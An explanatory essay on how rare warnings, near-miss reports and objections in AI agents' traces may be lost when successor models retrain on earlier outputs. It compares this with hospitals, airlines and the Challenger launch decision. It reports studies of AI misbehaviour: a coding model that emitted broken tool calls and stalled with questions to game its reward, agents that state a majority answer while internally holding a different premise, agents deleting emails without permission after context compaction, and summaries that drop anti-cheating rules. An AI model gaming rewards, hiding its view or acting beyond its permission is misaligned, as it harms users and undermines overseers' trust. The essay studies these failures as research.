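# Loss of rare warnings and dissenting records when models retrain on their own outputs

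## How an agent's records become training data

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes text, and the software, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and passes the results back to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

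Each run of an agent can leave a trace, which is the full record of its instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and messages. Developers read traces to find faults and also train new models on them. A model trained partly or wholly on an earlier model's outputs is a successor model. Researchers call the process recursive training when every generation is trained on data that the previous generation produced.

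Most traces record routine work, but a few record a mistake that almost took a service down, an argument against a decision, or a moment when the agent stopped and asked a person. These events can reach a successor model only if their traces survive every step between the run and the training set, and because such traces are rare, they may be the first to be lost.

### From a trace to a successor model

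Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write a trace as a sequence:

τ = (s, u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ))

Here s is the standing instruction to the agent, u is the task, each a is something the model produced, and each o is what came back from the environment. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the a parts, and everything else serves only as context. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the technical report on an open model from IQuest Research, describes excluding user instructions and tool results from the training objective in this way. A successor can therefore learn how to respond to alerts from a monitoring tool's alert, but it learns to write warnings only from those the agent itself wrote. This conclusion follows from how the objective works rather than from a finding about warnings.

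The process begins with logging. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its agents in isolated environments and stores every command and its result in order, so that engineers can replay any session. The same report describes how record-keeping can unintentionally bias the data. If a model restarts its answer whenever a hardware fault or a more urgent job interrupts it, the data fills with short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model drifts towards them. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. Careless logging could similarly underrepresent any content that tends to appear in long runs.

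A log may also differ from what the model received. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) points out that production coding agents, unlike simple research set-ups, have session memory and compaction, which rewrites a long record into a shorter one. A transcript can therefore contain a warning that was no longer in the model's input when it acted. For this reason, *Roller* (2026), an open-source collection system from the Valen Team at three Chinese universities, links the session log to evidence of the model calls.

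Developers cut the record further before training. In one experiment, *Roller* blanked any stretch of reasoning longer than 2,000 characters and then fine-tuned a model to make slides. The grader's score rose from 9.40 to 9.62, with all 20 tasks reported complete. Blanking all the reasoning raised the score to 9.70, but only seven tasks were reported complete. An agent may note a doubt in its reasoning and never act on it, so a cut that improves slides could also delete the only record of that doubt, though the experiment did not test this.

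The next step is selecting which runs to keep. IQuest Research built more than a million task instances, ran an agent on each, and kept the trajectories that *IQuest-Q1* describes as "valid and complete". Many developers keep only the runs that succeeded, but success is a coarse label. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, notes that a successful attempt can include unintended changes and that an attempt the environment blocked late can include useful work. Its scoring scheme therefore records side effects and the causes of failure separately from the result. This information could help someone find near misses among successful runs, although the report uses it to judge how good a demonstration each run makes.

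The selected material can change a model in several ways. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the text in the retained traces. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, then makes its actions more or less likely according to a score. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own runs, and teacher models supply the probabilities it should have given to each next token. *DeepSeek-V4* merges more than ten specialist teachers into one student this way. Fine-tuning can use a warning from a trace that people saved long ago, but reinforcement learning can reward a warning only if the model writes it during training, however many old examples are archived.

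Once deployed, the new model produces records that can be used in the next round of training. The clearest public account of this full loop comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent in it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, to users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and releases the updated model. One cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the method raised the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both metrics measure fairly prompt approval, so a warning that proves right a month later would hardly affect either.

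Jackson and colleagues also report two faults that bear on selection and escalation. At first the company discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalized for discarded runs. Later Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalize code it had not written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply had the team not changed the reward. Until then, training was increasing a behaviour that resembles escalation, though for bad reasons, so retraining does not always push an agent towards silence.

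### Weights and memory

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training changes them. An agent's memory is text outside the model, such as a file of notes that the harness gives the model at the start of a run. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for learning during use in a field that long concentrated on learning during training.

Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "wait for the backup to finish before migrating the database". If someone deletes the line, the next run won't have the warning, but restoring the line brings it back. A lesson in the model's weights survives even if every note is deleted, but if it disappears in retraining, the developer needs the original trace, or something like it, to teach it again.

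Replacing a model makes this distinction sharper. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior one. A model built this way inherits no weights, so anything it takes from its predecessors has to come through training data or notes someone gives it.

### How ordinary the practice is

Training on agents' own runs is now standard, but the term covers two practices. In the first, developers generate runs specifically for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 agent tasks for reinforcement learning, including 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 coding tasks. DeepSeek took the prompts from the internet or synthesized them, and did not draw them from real users. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds the same reliance on synthetic data in the reports on several other leading models. Such runs can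 contain warnings, but mostly about hazards in practice environments.

The other practice is to train on records of real work. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and keep that data for five years. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains on inputs, outputs and surrounding context from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists both user interactions and AI-generated data among the training sources.

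These policies exclude the business records where one would look for operational warnings. Anthropic excludes its commercial services and GitHub excludes its business and enterprise plans, so the records of an agent that maintains a bank's servers would normally not be used for training. Records from the developers' own employees are a likelier source. GitHub already trains on interactions from Microsoft employees and plans to add those of its own staff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may use data from employees' work with internal-only models, and that models not on the market generated some of the synthetic data.

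Outsiders cannot learn how much of this material goes into training or which traces the filters remove. The Claude Opus 5 training data summary, which EU law requires, gives neither amounts nor selection rules for agent records. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found vague and incomplete summaries from developers, and no summary for 46 models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on disclosure, asks each company for its five largest sources of usage data and of synthetic data. It finds that training data is one of the areas where companies are most opaque. A company could get full marks on those questions without revealing whether a filter had removed the traces that contained objections.

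### Near misses, objections and escalations

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or late correction. Suppose an agent sets out to delete old test databases, but a wrong setting points its command at the live customer database. The command fails because the agent's access expired an hour earlier. The agent notices the wrong address, corrects it and finishes the job. The trace contains evidence of the near miss either way, but it contains a report only if the agent writes down what nearly happened.

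A dissenting record is a written objection to a decision that a group made anyway. For example, an agent reviewing a software release might write that nobody has tested the procedure for undoing it, and the team might still go ahead. The agent's message may be worth keeping even if the release goes well.

Escalation means an agent stops and passes a decision or concern to a person or a higher authority. An agent replacing old passwords might discover that one of them also unlocks the payment system, and ask the engineer on duty before changing that password. Its run may end there with the task unfinished.

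All of these are warning records: near-miss reports, objections or escalations that appear in a trace or in a document made from traces.

### Distributions, tails and model collapse

A language model learns how likely different pieces of text are in different circumstances. The possible texts and their probabilities form a distribution. Successful routine updates make up most of an operations agent's distribution. The tail consists of rare items, such as a run in which a backup job overwrote the only good backup.

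Rare items are easy to lose because a model's output is always a finite sample. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that some rare events will not appear in a model's output, and if the next model trains only on that output, it has no examples of them to learn from. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," he said. Repeating the cycle removes more rare items, and common material becomes a larger share of the data.

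Researchers call the degradation of models under recursive training model collapse, but they differ on when it begins. The article in Communications of the ACM introduces it as a slide into gibberish, whereas Gal's account starts much earlier, when the model forgets tail events. A model could lose every rare warning and still write fluent, competent text. In the Communications article, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford notes that developers usually add new data to the old data instead of replacing it, which slows the decline. DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of its web data, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives model collapse as the reason.

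### Four claims and a running example

The worry about lost warnings combines four claims, and each could be true or false separately:

1. Rare content is lost when models train on the outputs of earlier models.
2. Warnings are lost faster than ordinary content that is equally rare.
3. The loss matters for safety.
4. Weighting or reserving training data can prevent it.

The second claim does not follow from the first. A warning about a faulty script and a remark about an obscure file format, each in a single trace, may be equally likely to disappear. The warning would disappear sooner only if something affected it differently, such as a filter that removes unfinished runs. Such a filter could also make the second claim true where the first is false, in a company that preserves its old data well but removes the escalations. The third claim does not follow from the first two either. Losing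 the record may do little harm if an access control blocks the dangerous command anyway, or if the successor can work out the hazard from general knowledge. The fourth claim could fail because nobody can reliably find the warnings to weight them, or because a model trained on too many of them starts refusing harmless tasks, which is known as over-refusal.

No published experiment appears to have followed warning records from one generation of models to the next. The evidence comes from related behaviour, other kinds of rare content, and calculation. For the calculations, suppose a company has 10,000 traces from its operations agent and intends to train the successor on them. Fifty of the traces contain a warning, each about a different hazard. These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of how often real agents write warnings.

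Because the hazards differ, each of the fifty traces is the only record of its hazard, and losing one removes that hazard from the training set. If all fifty concerned the same faulty script, the company could lose most of them and still have the lesson in its data.

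## How human organizations lose near misses and objections

The fifty warnings in the example exist because the agent wrote them down, but people who notice a hazard at work often write nothing. When they do speak up, their managers may treat a near miss as good news, or hear an objection and go ahead anyway. Researchers have studied these losses for decades in hospitals, airlines and spaceflight, where people had strong reasons to preserve warnings.

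### Fixing the problem and moving on

A teaching hospital in Ontario told its staff to report any circumstance in which a patient suffered harm or potential harm from care. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people who worked there, mostly nurses and doctors, about safety problems they could fix on the spot. Most fixed the problem and filed no report. One educator described nurses who opened five or six alcohol swabs before finding one that wasn't dry, then went back to work. The hospital could look for the cause only after someone asked why the swabs kept coming out dry.

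Some staff saw no point in reporting an event that had hurt nobody. A nurse described colleagues who pick up the wrong intravenous fluid, notice, and put it back. The nurse knew this counted as a near miss, but said staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every one. Others treated each problem as specific to one patient. A nurse who could not read a prescription phoned the doctor, gave the right dose and considered the matter closed, although the same doctor's handwriting might mislead someone else the next day. Some problems were so frequent that staff had stopped seeing them as problems. Radiology requests went missing so often that people carried them over by hand.

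Because of that last habit, a common hazard can leave few records, so the number of warnings in an archive is a poor guide to the number of hazards.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, measured near-miss reporting at a Chinese hospital with 1,132 nurses. The hospital required nurses to report near misses, but its reporting system received only 22 reports in 2020, about one for every 51 nurses. In a survey, 50.7% of nurses said they rarely or never reported mistakes that were caught before reaching the patient, and 4% said they always did. Many would not have known what to report, since only 33% picked the correct definition of a near miss from four options, while 42% picked the definition of a hazard.

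The nurses did warn one another about near misses by posting them in the messaging app WeChat, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody could easily consult those messages later. The survey covers one hospital and relies on nurses' accounts of themselves. The count of 22 does not rely on those accounts, but it gives no reporting rate because nobody knows how many near misses the hospital had that year.

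### Near misses that look like successes

Even when everyone hears about a near miss, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge such an event by how it ended, count it as a success and feel safer afterwards, even though chance helped to prevent the failure. Their argument depends on the idea that a lucky escape can lower the risk people feel without changing the risk they could calculate.

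In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data on past failures and gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses, so that a comparison of the groups could show whether news of a near miss makes people more or less careful. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, who later worked with both researchers, summarized this line of research in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. He said that people naturally tend to see near misses as successes rather than as signs that something is wrong.

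The case of the agent whose expired access kept it from deleting the live customer database shows why. One manager could conclude that the access controls work, while another could conclude that only an accident of timing saved the data. Both have the facts right, but only the second is likely to look for the setting that was wrong.

Airlines do better than this, within limits. Using data on American carriers from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognized category already known to have caused accidents. A new kind of near miss met neither condition. Even good measurements can be hard to interpret. In one month at Atlanta's airport, a surveillance system found 21 occasions, out of 253,360 interactions, when aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway.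 The three researchers ask whether such a figure is a sign of danger or of skill.

When a group repeatedly takes the comforting view, its standards can shift through normalization of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes ordinary because nothing bad seems to follow from it. Georgetown University gives the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which landed at Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000. The pilots used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft crashed through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

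### Learning from one event or none

If accidents are rare and near misses are ambiguous, an organization has very little to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for learning anyway. The organization can experience the rare event more richly, and it can simulate experience it never had.

*Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) describes three ways to carry out the first strategy. Members of the organization can examine more aspects of an event as it unfolds, collect interpretations from more people and different kinds of people, and compare what each person wanted from the outcome, since people disagree about which results matter. After the failed deletion, a database engineer might see a bad setting, a security engineer might see an expired password that happened to help, and a manager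 might see a job that finished on time. A report that kept all three views would hold more lessons than one that kept only the agreed account.

The strategy of simulation treats what happened as one draw from many things that could have happened. People study near-histories, which are events that almost occurred, and invent hypothetical histories. To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose that a faulty procedure runs 20 times and has a 5% chance of causing an accident each time. The chance of no accident is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, an organization that records only accidents would have no record of the fault and might think the procedure safe, while one that records near misses could have up to 20 observations of it.

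March and colleagues weigh the need for people to agree on what an event meant against the need to understand it correctly. Conflicting interpretations may be closer to the truth, but they leave people without a common rule to follow. Beck and Plowman think middle managers could help by drawing out conflicting views early and combining them later. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where they argue that middle managers had too little part in interpreting events. They offer only this case and don't test the proposal, but it gives a reason to keep a dissenting record even when the dissenter turns out to be wrong, because the record preserves a second interpretation of an event that may never recur.

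### How conformity removes useful disagreement

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to study the loss of disagreement. The simulated reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organization's procedures, norms and rules are represented by a code, which also contains a belief about every fact. At the start, the people's beliefs are random and the code's are all 0. Nobody can observe reality directly.

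Two things then happen in every period:

1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code holds an opinion and a person disagrees with it, the person switches to the code's opinion with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
2. The code learns from people who outperform it. March takes everyone whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code's do. If most of this group disagrees with the code about a fact, the code switches with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who do not.

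With p₂ at 0.5 and a margin k of three people, for instance, the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Both rules reduce differences, so people and code converge until they hold the same belief, true or false, about every fact. After that, nothing changes. March ran 80 simulations for each setting and measured how accurate the organization's beliefs were at the end. The results were by far the best when the code learned quickly from people and they learned slowly from it.

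Slow socialization helps because correct but unusual beliefs last longer. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and one person is right. If the code does not change, that person's belief survives t periods with probability (1 − p₁)ᵗ. The chance that it survives three periods is 0.1% when p₁ is 0.9 and 73% when p₁ is 0.1. Quick learners gain at first, since the code is usually more accurate than the average person, but they give up beliefs that could have improved the code.

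March also divided the staff into fast learners, with p₁ at 0.9, and slow learners, with p₁ at 0.1. At the same average learning speed, a mixed organization ended up knowing more than a uniform one. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement along the way, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had an obvious incentive to learn slowly.

New staff can supply disagreement too. In a further version, people leave at random and newcomers with random beliefs replace them. If socialization is fast, moderate turnover improves the code, even though the average newcomer knows less than the person who left. The effect is larger when the world changes. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping per period and there was no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then sank to chance, because everyone agreed and nobody was left to correct it. With 10% turnover per period,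 the code stayed moderately accurate. March adds that recruits must not be chosen for their closeness to the existing code, a condition that a successor model trained on its predecessor's outputs would not meet.

March's simulation is about diversity in general, however. Its results support keeping varied views for longer, but they do not show that slow learning would save a rare warning. Even at the slowest rate of socialization, one person who is right cannot change the code's belief if most of the others who outperform the code share that belief. The simulation also weights every fact equally, so a belief that would prevent a disaster counts no more than a trivial one.

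*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) applies a related idea to a whole industry by simulating 100 firms. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depend on one another. A firm first tries to improve by changing one decision at a time, and when no single change helps, it may learn from others. In one version of the simulation, it copies part of the best performer among ten neighbours. In another, it consults a common catalogue of practices, works out how well several of them would suit its own situation, and adopts the best.

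Copying reduced variety faster than the catalogue did. Over the second half of the 400 rounds, the share of distinct firms fell from 0.980 to 0.839 when firms copied the best neighbour, and from 0.975 to 0.915 when they chose from the catalogue. The two versions performed about equally well at the halfway point, but by the end the catalogue had led to better solutions. Learning from a common source therefore need not make everyone alike, at least where each learner checks the advice against its own circumstances. However, the versions differ in several ways, and Almirall and Tucci do not attribute the result to the catalogue alone.

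The catalogue's admission rule matters more for warnings. A practice enters only if at least two of the ten leading designs share it, so anything a single firm does is left out, however useful. Recurrence also responds slowly when conditions change. When the researchers redrew all the payoffs, 93.4% of the listed practices still met the test for inclusion, but the differences in how well they suited each firm, which make choosing among them worthwhile, fell to 58.1% of their earlier level. A developer who kept only lessons that appeared in several traces would lose all fifty warnings in the running example, because each concerns a different hazard.

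### Forgetting after a disaster

Organizations can also learn a lesson thoroughly and lose it later. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that firms shift their focus back and forth between safety and other goals, such as innovation or efficiency. They built the theory from NASA's shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies.

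According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, the test covered 146 firms from 1997 to 2004, of which 48 had a serious drug error. Such an error could lead to a drug's withdrawal, the regulator's refusal to approve one, or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles related to new clinical trials. This caution faded over time as staff left, new executives arrived, firms reorganized, investors pressed for other things, and a long spell without errors made people complacent. Polidoro said no data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm could excel at safety and its other goals at the same time.

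These measures track attention, which is not quite the same as memory. A firm that goes back to filing patents may have forgotten the error, or it may have fixed the cause and moved on for good reason. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually loses valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can rid an organization of knowledge it is better off without. Discarding a warning about a script the company has since retired would be intentional forgetting. Even so, the pattern Haunschild and colleagues found does not depend on anyone deciding that the lesson was out of date.

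The Challenger disaster also shows what can happen to an objection that people voice clearly and in time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this normalization of deviance. She argued that the working group gradually changed its idea of what was normal over successive flights, without anyone having to break rules knowingly.

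The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves, overrode their engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

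In Vaughan's account, the engineers' evidence looked weak partly because they were arguing against a level of risk that everyone, including them, had already accepted. After the call, Thiokol sent NASA a written recommendation to launch, and the officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. If the flight had gone well, anyone who later read only that document would have learned that Thiokol supported the launch. The public knows about the objection because a presidential commission questioned the people involved after the disaster.

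### How far the comparison with models goes

A nurse who swaps the wrong fluid for the right one and an agent that corrects a wrong database address both leave a hazard for whoever comes next. If the nurse doesn't report the mistake, the reporting system has one report fewer. When an agent doesn't report a problem, its trace still exists, and a developer who trains on that trace gives the agent's successor an example of fixing a problem without reporting it. Suppose an agent corrected the same kind of wrong address in 40 runs and reported it in two of them. A model that fitted those runs exactly would report the problem 5% of the time. Training on runs in which an agent suppressed its disagreement with other agents could teach its successor to stay silent in the same way.

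Normalization of deviance also has a partial parallel in model training. A developer who keeps runs because they succeeded judges them by their outcomes, as Dillon and Tinsley say managers do, and can let near misses through the filter without noticing them. But Vaughan described people who examined the damage and talked themselves into accepting it, whereas a filter doesn't reason about what it accepts. A developer can also correct the filter's rule in an afternoon if somebody sees the problem.

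People and training also give weight to rare events in different ways. A serious error happens once and can still redirect a drug company for a time. Ordinary language model training has no built-in equivalent of alarm. It adjusts the model to lower the average

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

where N is the number of examples and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to example i. If each trace counts once, the fifty warning traces supply 50 of the 10,000 terms, or 0.5%, whether they describe a lost customer database or a misspelled file name. Developers can change those weights, but the formula does not do it for them.

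The contrast is weaker for two reasons. Text that the model finds surprising usually changes its weights more than text it already predicts well, so an unfamiliar warning may have more influence than its share of the training data suggests. The model also learns what to write in a given context, so a warning that is rare overall can still be the usual response to one particular alert. The relevant frequency is then how often agents responded to that alert with a warning.

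People don't always overweight rare events either. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a theory in which people choose whatever worked best on similar past occasions, which may be few. Someone who relies on fewer than five such occasions is likely to give a rare loss too little weight. In the running example, if a supervisor judged the operations agent by 20 traces picked at random, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them contained a warning. People can pay too much attention to vivid disasters and too little to hazards they know only from their own uneventful experience.

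The timing of the loss also differs. A drug company can become less cautious even if its files stay the same, whereas a lesson in a model's weights is at risk only when the developer retrains or replaces the model. But that can happen far more often. NASA's two disasters were 17 years apart, while one of Cursor's training cycles takes about five hours.

Human organizations also have sources of memory outside the people who do the work. A review of the book *Close Calls* on an LSE blog calls civil aviation's dedication to examining its own failures unparalleled. It notes that organizations have fewer accidents as they become safer, so near misses become an important source of lessons. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an accident from outside. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, describes it in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*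 as an independent federal agency that Congress charged with establishing the causes of accidents and serious incidents.

The collision in that report, between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport in 2025, also shows that keeping records of near misses is not enough to prevent an accident. Michigan Public (2025) reported the NTSB's analysis of 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The analysis found 15,214 close-proximity events between commercial airplanes and helicopters, including 85 in which the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The data existed before the collision, but according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the Federal Aviation Administration did not analyse it sufficiently or act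 in time. It also did not act on local recommendations. The NTSB included both failures in the probable cause.

A developer who stores every trace could have a better archive than any airline, but the problem at Reagan National would remain until someone searched the archive for warnings. If the developer deletes old traces, no one can search them, and there may be no outside body with the authority to ask what was lost.

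The comparison is weakest on the number of separate minds. March's organization had 50 people with different beliefs, and a real company has veterans who remember an argument long after the minutes are lost. A thousand copies of one agent share the same weights. They can behave differently because their instructions, notes and tasks differ, but if retraining removes a lesson from the weights, every copy that runs on those weights loses it, and no copy has learned it separately.

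## What is lost when agents stay silent or condense their records

An agent usually keeps nothing from a run except what it wrote down or what the harness saved. A warning can disappear before any training begins if the agent never wrote it down or a later summary left it out. By contrast, a nurse who corrects a mistake without reporting it still knows what happened and can be interviewed about it later.

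The evidence here is also indirect. The closest results concern users' instructions, such as an order not to delete anything without permission. Other experiments deal with disagreements about facts, tips for using software, hedged claims and minority opinions, which only partly resemble warnings.

### Agreement that hides a different premise

Developers often have several agents debate a question until they agree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked what happens inside an agent that drops a correct answer to join the majority.

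The test questions take two steps. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to work out that the country is Spain, and then that the capital is Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

Ni and Zou examine the agent's activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, just as the agent begins its second answer. They use the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a model is poised to produce. A hit means "Spain" ranks among the top 100 tokens in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. The score is the hit rate for the agent's original premise minus the rate for an unrelated one, so a score near 0 means the lens detected no sign of the premise.

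The table covers agents that gave in. Ni and Zou ran the test once with the agent's earlier answer visible in the conversation and once with it hidden.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

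When the answer was visible, three of the four models still represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer, but Llama barely did. When the answer was hidden, all four did, so a model can work out the premise again from the question and still write something that conflicts with it.

Ni and Zou distinguish representing a premise from believing it. They also added the premise's direction to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B this restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. A low score doesn't show that an agent has abandoned its premise. When a coordinator ordered agents to repeat a wrong claim whatever they believed, the scores fell close to zero in three models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

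The experiment used fairly small models and covers facts they already knew, which made up 3% to 9% of the question set. In a free debate without scripted peers, only Llama had enough agents that gave in for an analysis, and those 29 scored 0.20. In the first round, choosing the answer that the activations favoured was no more accurate than counting the stated answers, so unspoken premises aren't a source of better judgment.

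None of the agents was objecting to a dangerous plan, but if an agent reviewing a software release yielded in the same way, its trace would contain only its approval. Developers normally log text rather than activations, so a search of the archive would not find the objection. The records an agent can see also affect how often it yields. Hiding one earlier answer raised the rate from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B but lowered it in Llama. A summary that dropped an agent's earlier position might have a similar effect, but Ni and Zou did not test summaries.

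### Minority views in a summary

Even when an agent objects, the objection can be lost if whoever writes up the discussion leaves it out. Morton Thiokol's written recommendation to launch Challenger did not mention that the company's engineers had objected. Language models now write many summaries of discussions.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well models summarize public opinion. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 people in the United States wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models then summarized the 1,000 opinions on each question. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

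People who thought they were in a minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in meaning, whether or not the people who held them thought so. Those scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

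The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. People who saw themselves as a minority often wrote tentatively, with phrases like "I'm not sure", even when others had said much the same thing. The unusual opinions were often confident but made a rare argument, such as linking tariffs to conversations about race. The researchers suggest that models overlook the first kind because it is worded tentatively and the second because they focus on dominant themes. They base this on examples and did not test it by rewording the opinions.

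These results bear on dissent more directly than most of the evidence here, but the dissenters are members of the public and no group is overruling them. The gaps are also small, and the scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with people's, at about 0.48. A lower score means weaker representation, not necessarily omission. An agent's objection could still have both disadvantages. For example, "I'm not sure anyone has tested the rollback" is tentative, and it may be the only comment of its kind in a long discussion.

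### Instructions that disappear during a run

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Compaction usually begins when a long run approaches that limit. The harness has a model summarize the work so far, then continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards does not reach the model in later steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Context Compaction* that condensing a conversation can lead an agent to act without permission. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation, and a scripted user told the agent to continue without authorizing any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards.

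The instruction remained after compaction in only 25 of 100 sessions. Of the 75 that lost it, 28 ended with unauthorized deletions (37%), compared with two of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30. Losing the text therefore accounts for much of the harm, though some agents disobeyed the instruction even when it was in their context.

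Wang and colleagues then built a test suite called ConPACT. They inserted instructions into long records of chats, tool use and research, had several systems condense the records, and checked which instructions remained. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Every system was worst at keeping instructions about the process an agent should follow. Most systems kept an instruction more often if it came near the end. Retention was also higher in shorter records, reaching about 90% in tool-use records of 10,000 tokens. Labelling an instruction as important raised its retention from 9.1% to 22.0% in one comparison.

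The researchers built many of these records by joining separate conversations, so an early instruction may have looked irrelevant by the end. They therefore also tested 126 instructions that people had written in real software bug reports, using the records of the agents that worked on those reports. No system kept more than 28.6% of these instructions.

Newer models do better, but they still leave constraints out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

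In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that compaction kept 81% of users' instructions. What it lost was uneven:

- Descriptions of features to build disappeared 6.2% of the time.
- Instructions on how to work disappeared 35.9% of the time.
- Instructions on what to leave alone disappeared 36.8% of the time.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, but a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can also reread its files to see what it is building, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. When the researchers varied how often compaction happened, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on their benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice that rules were disappearing. The study doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating,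 because the cheating began before the first compaction.

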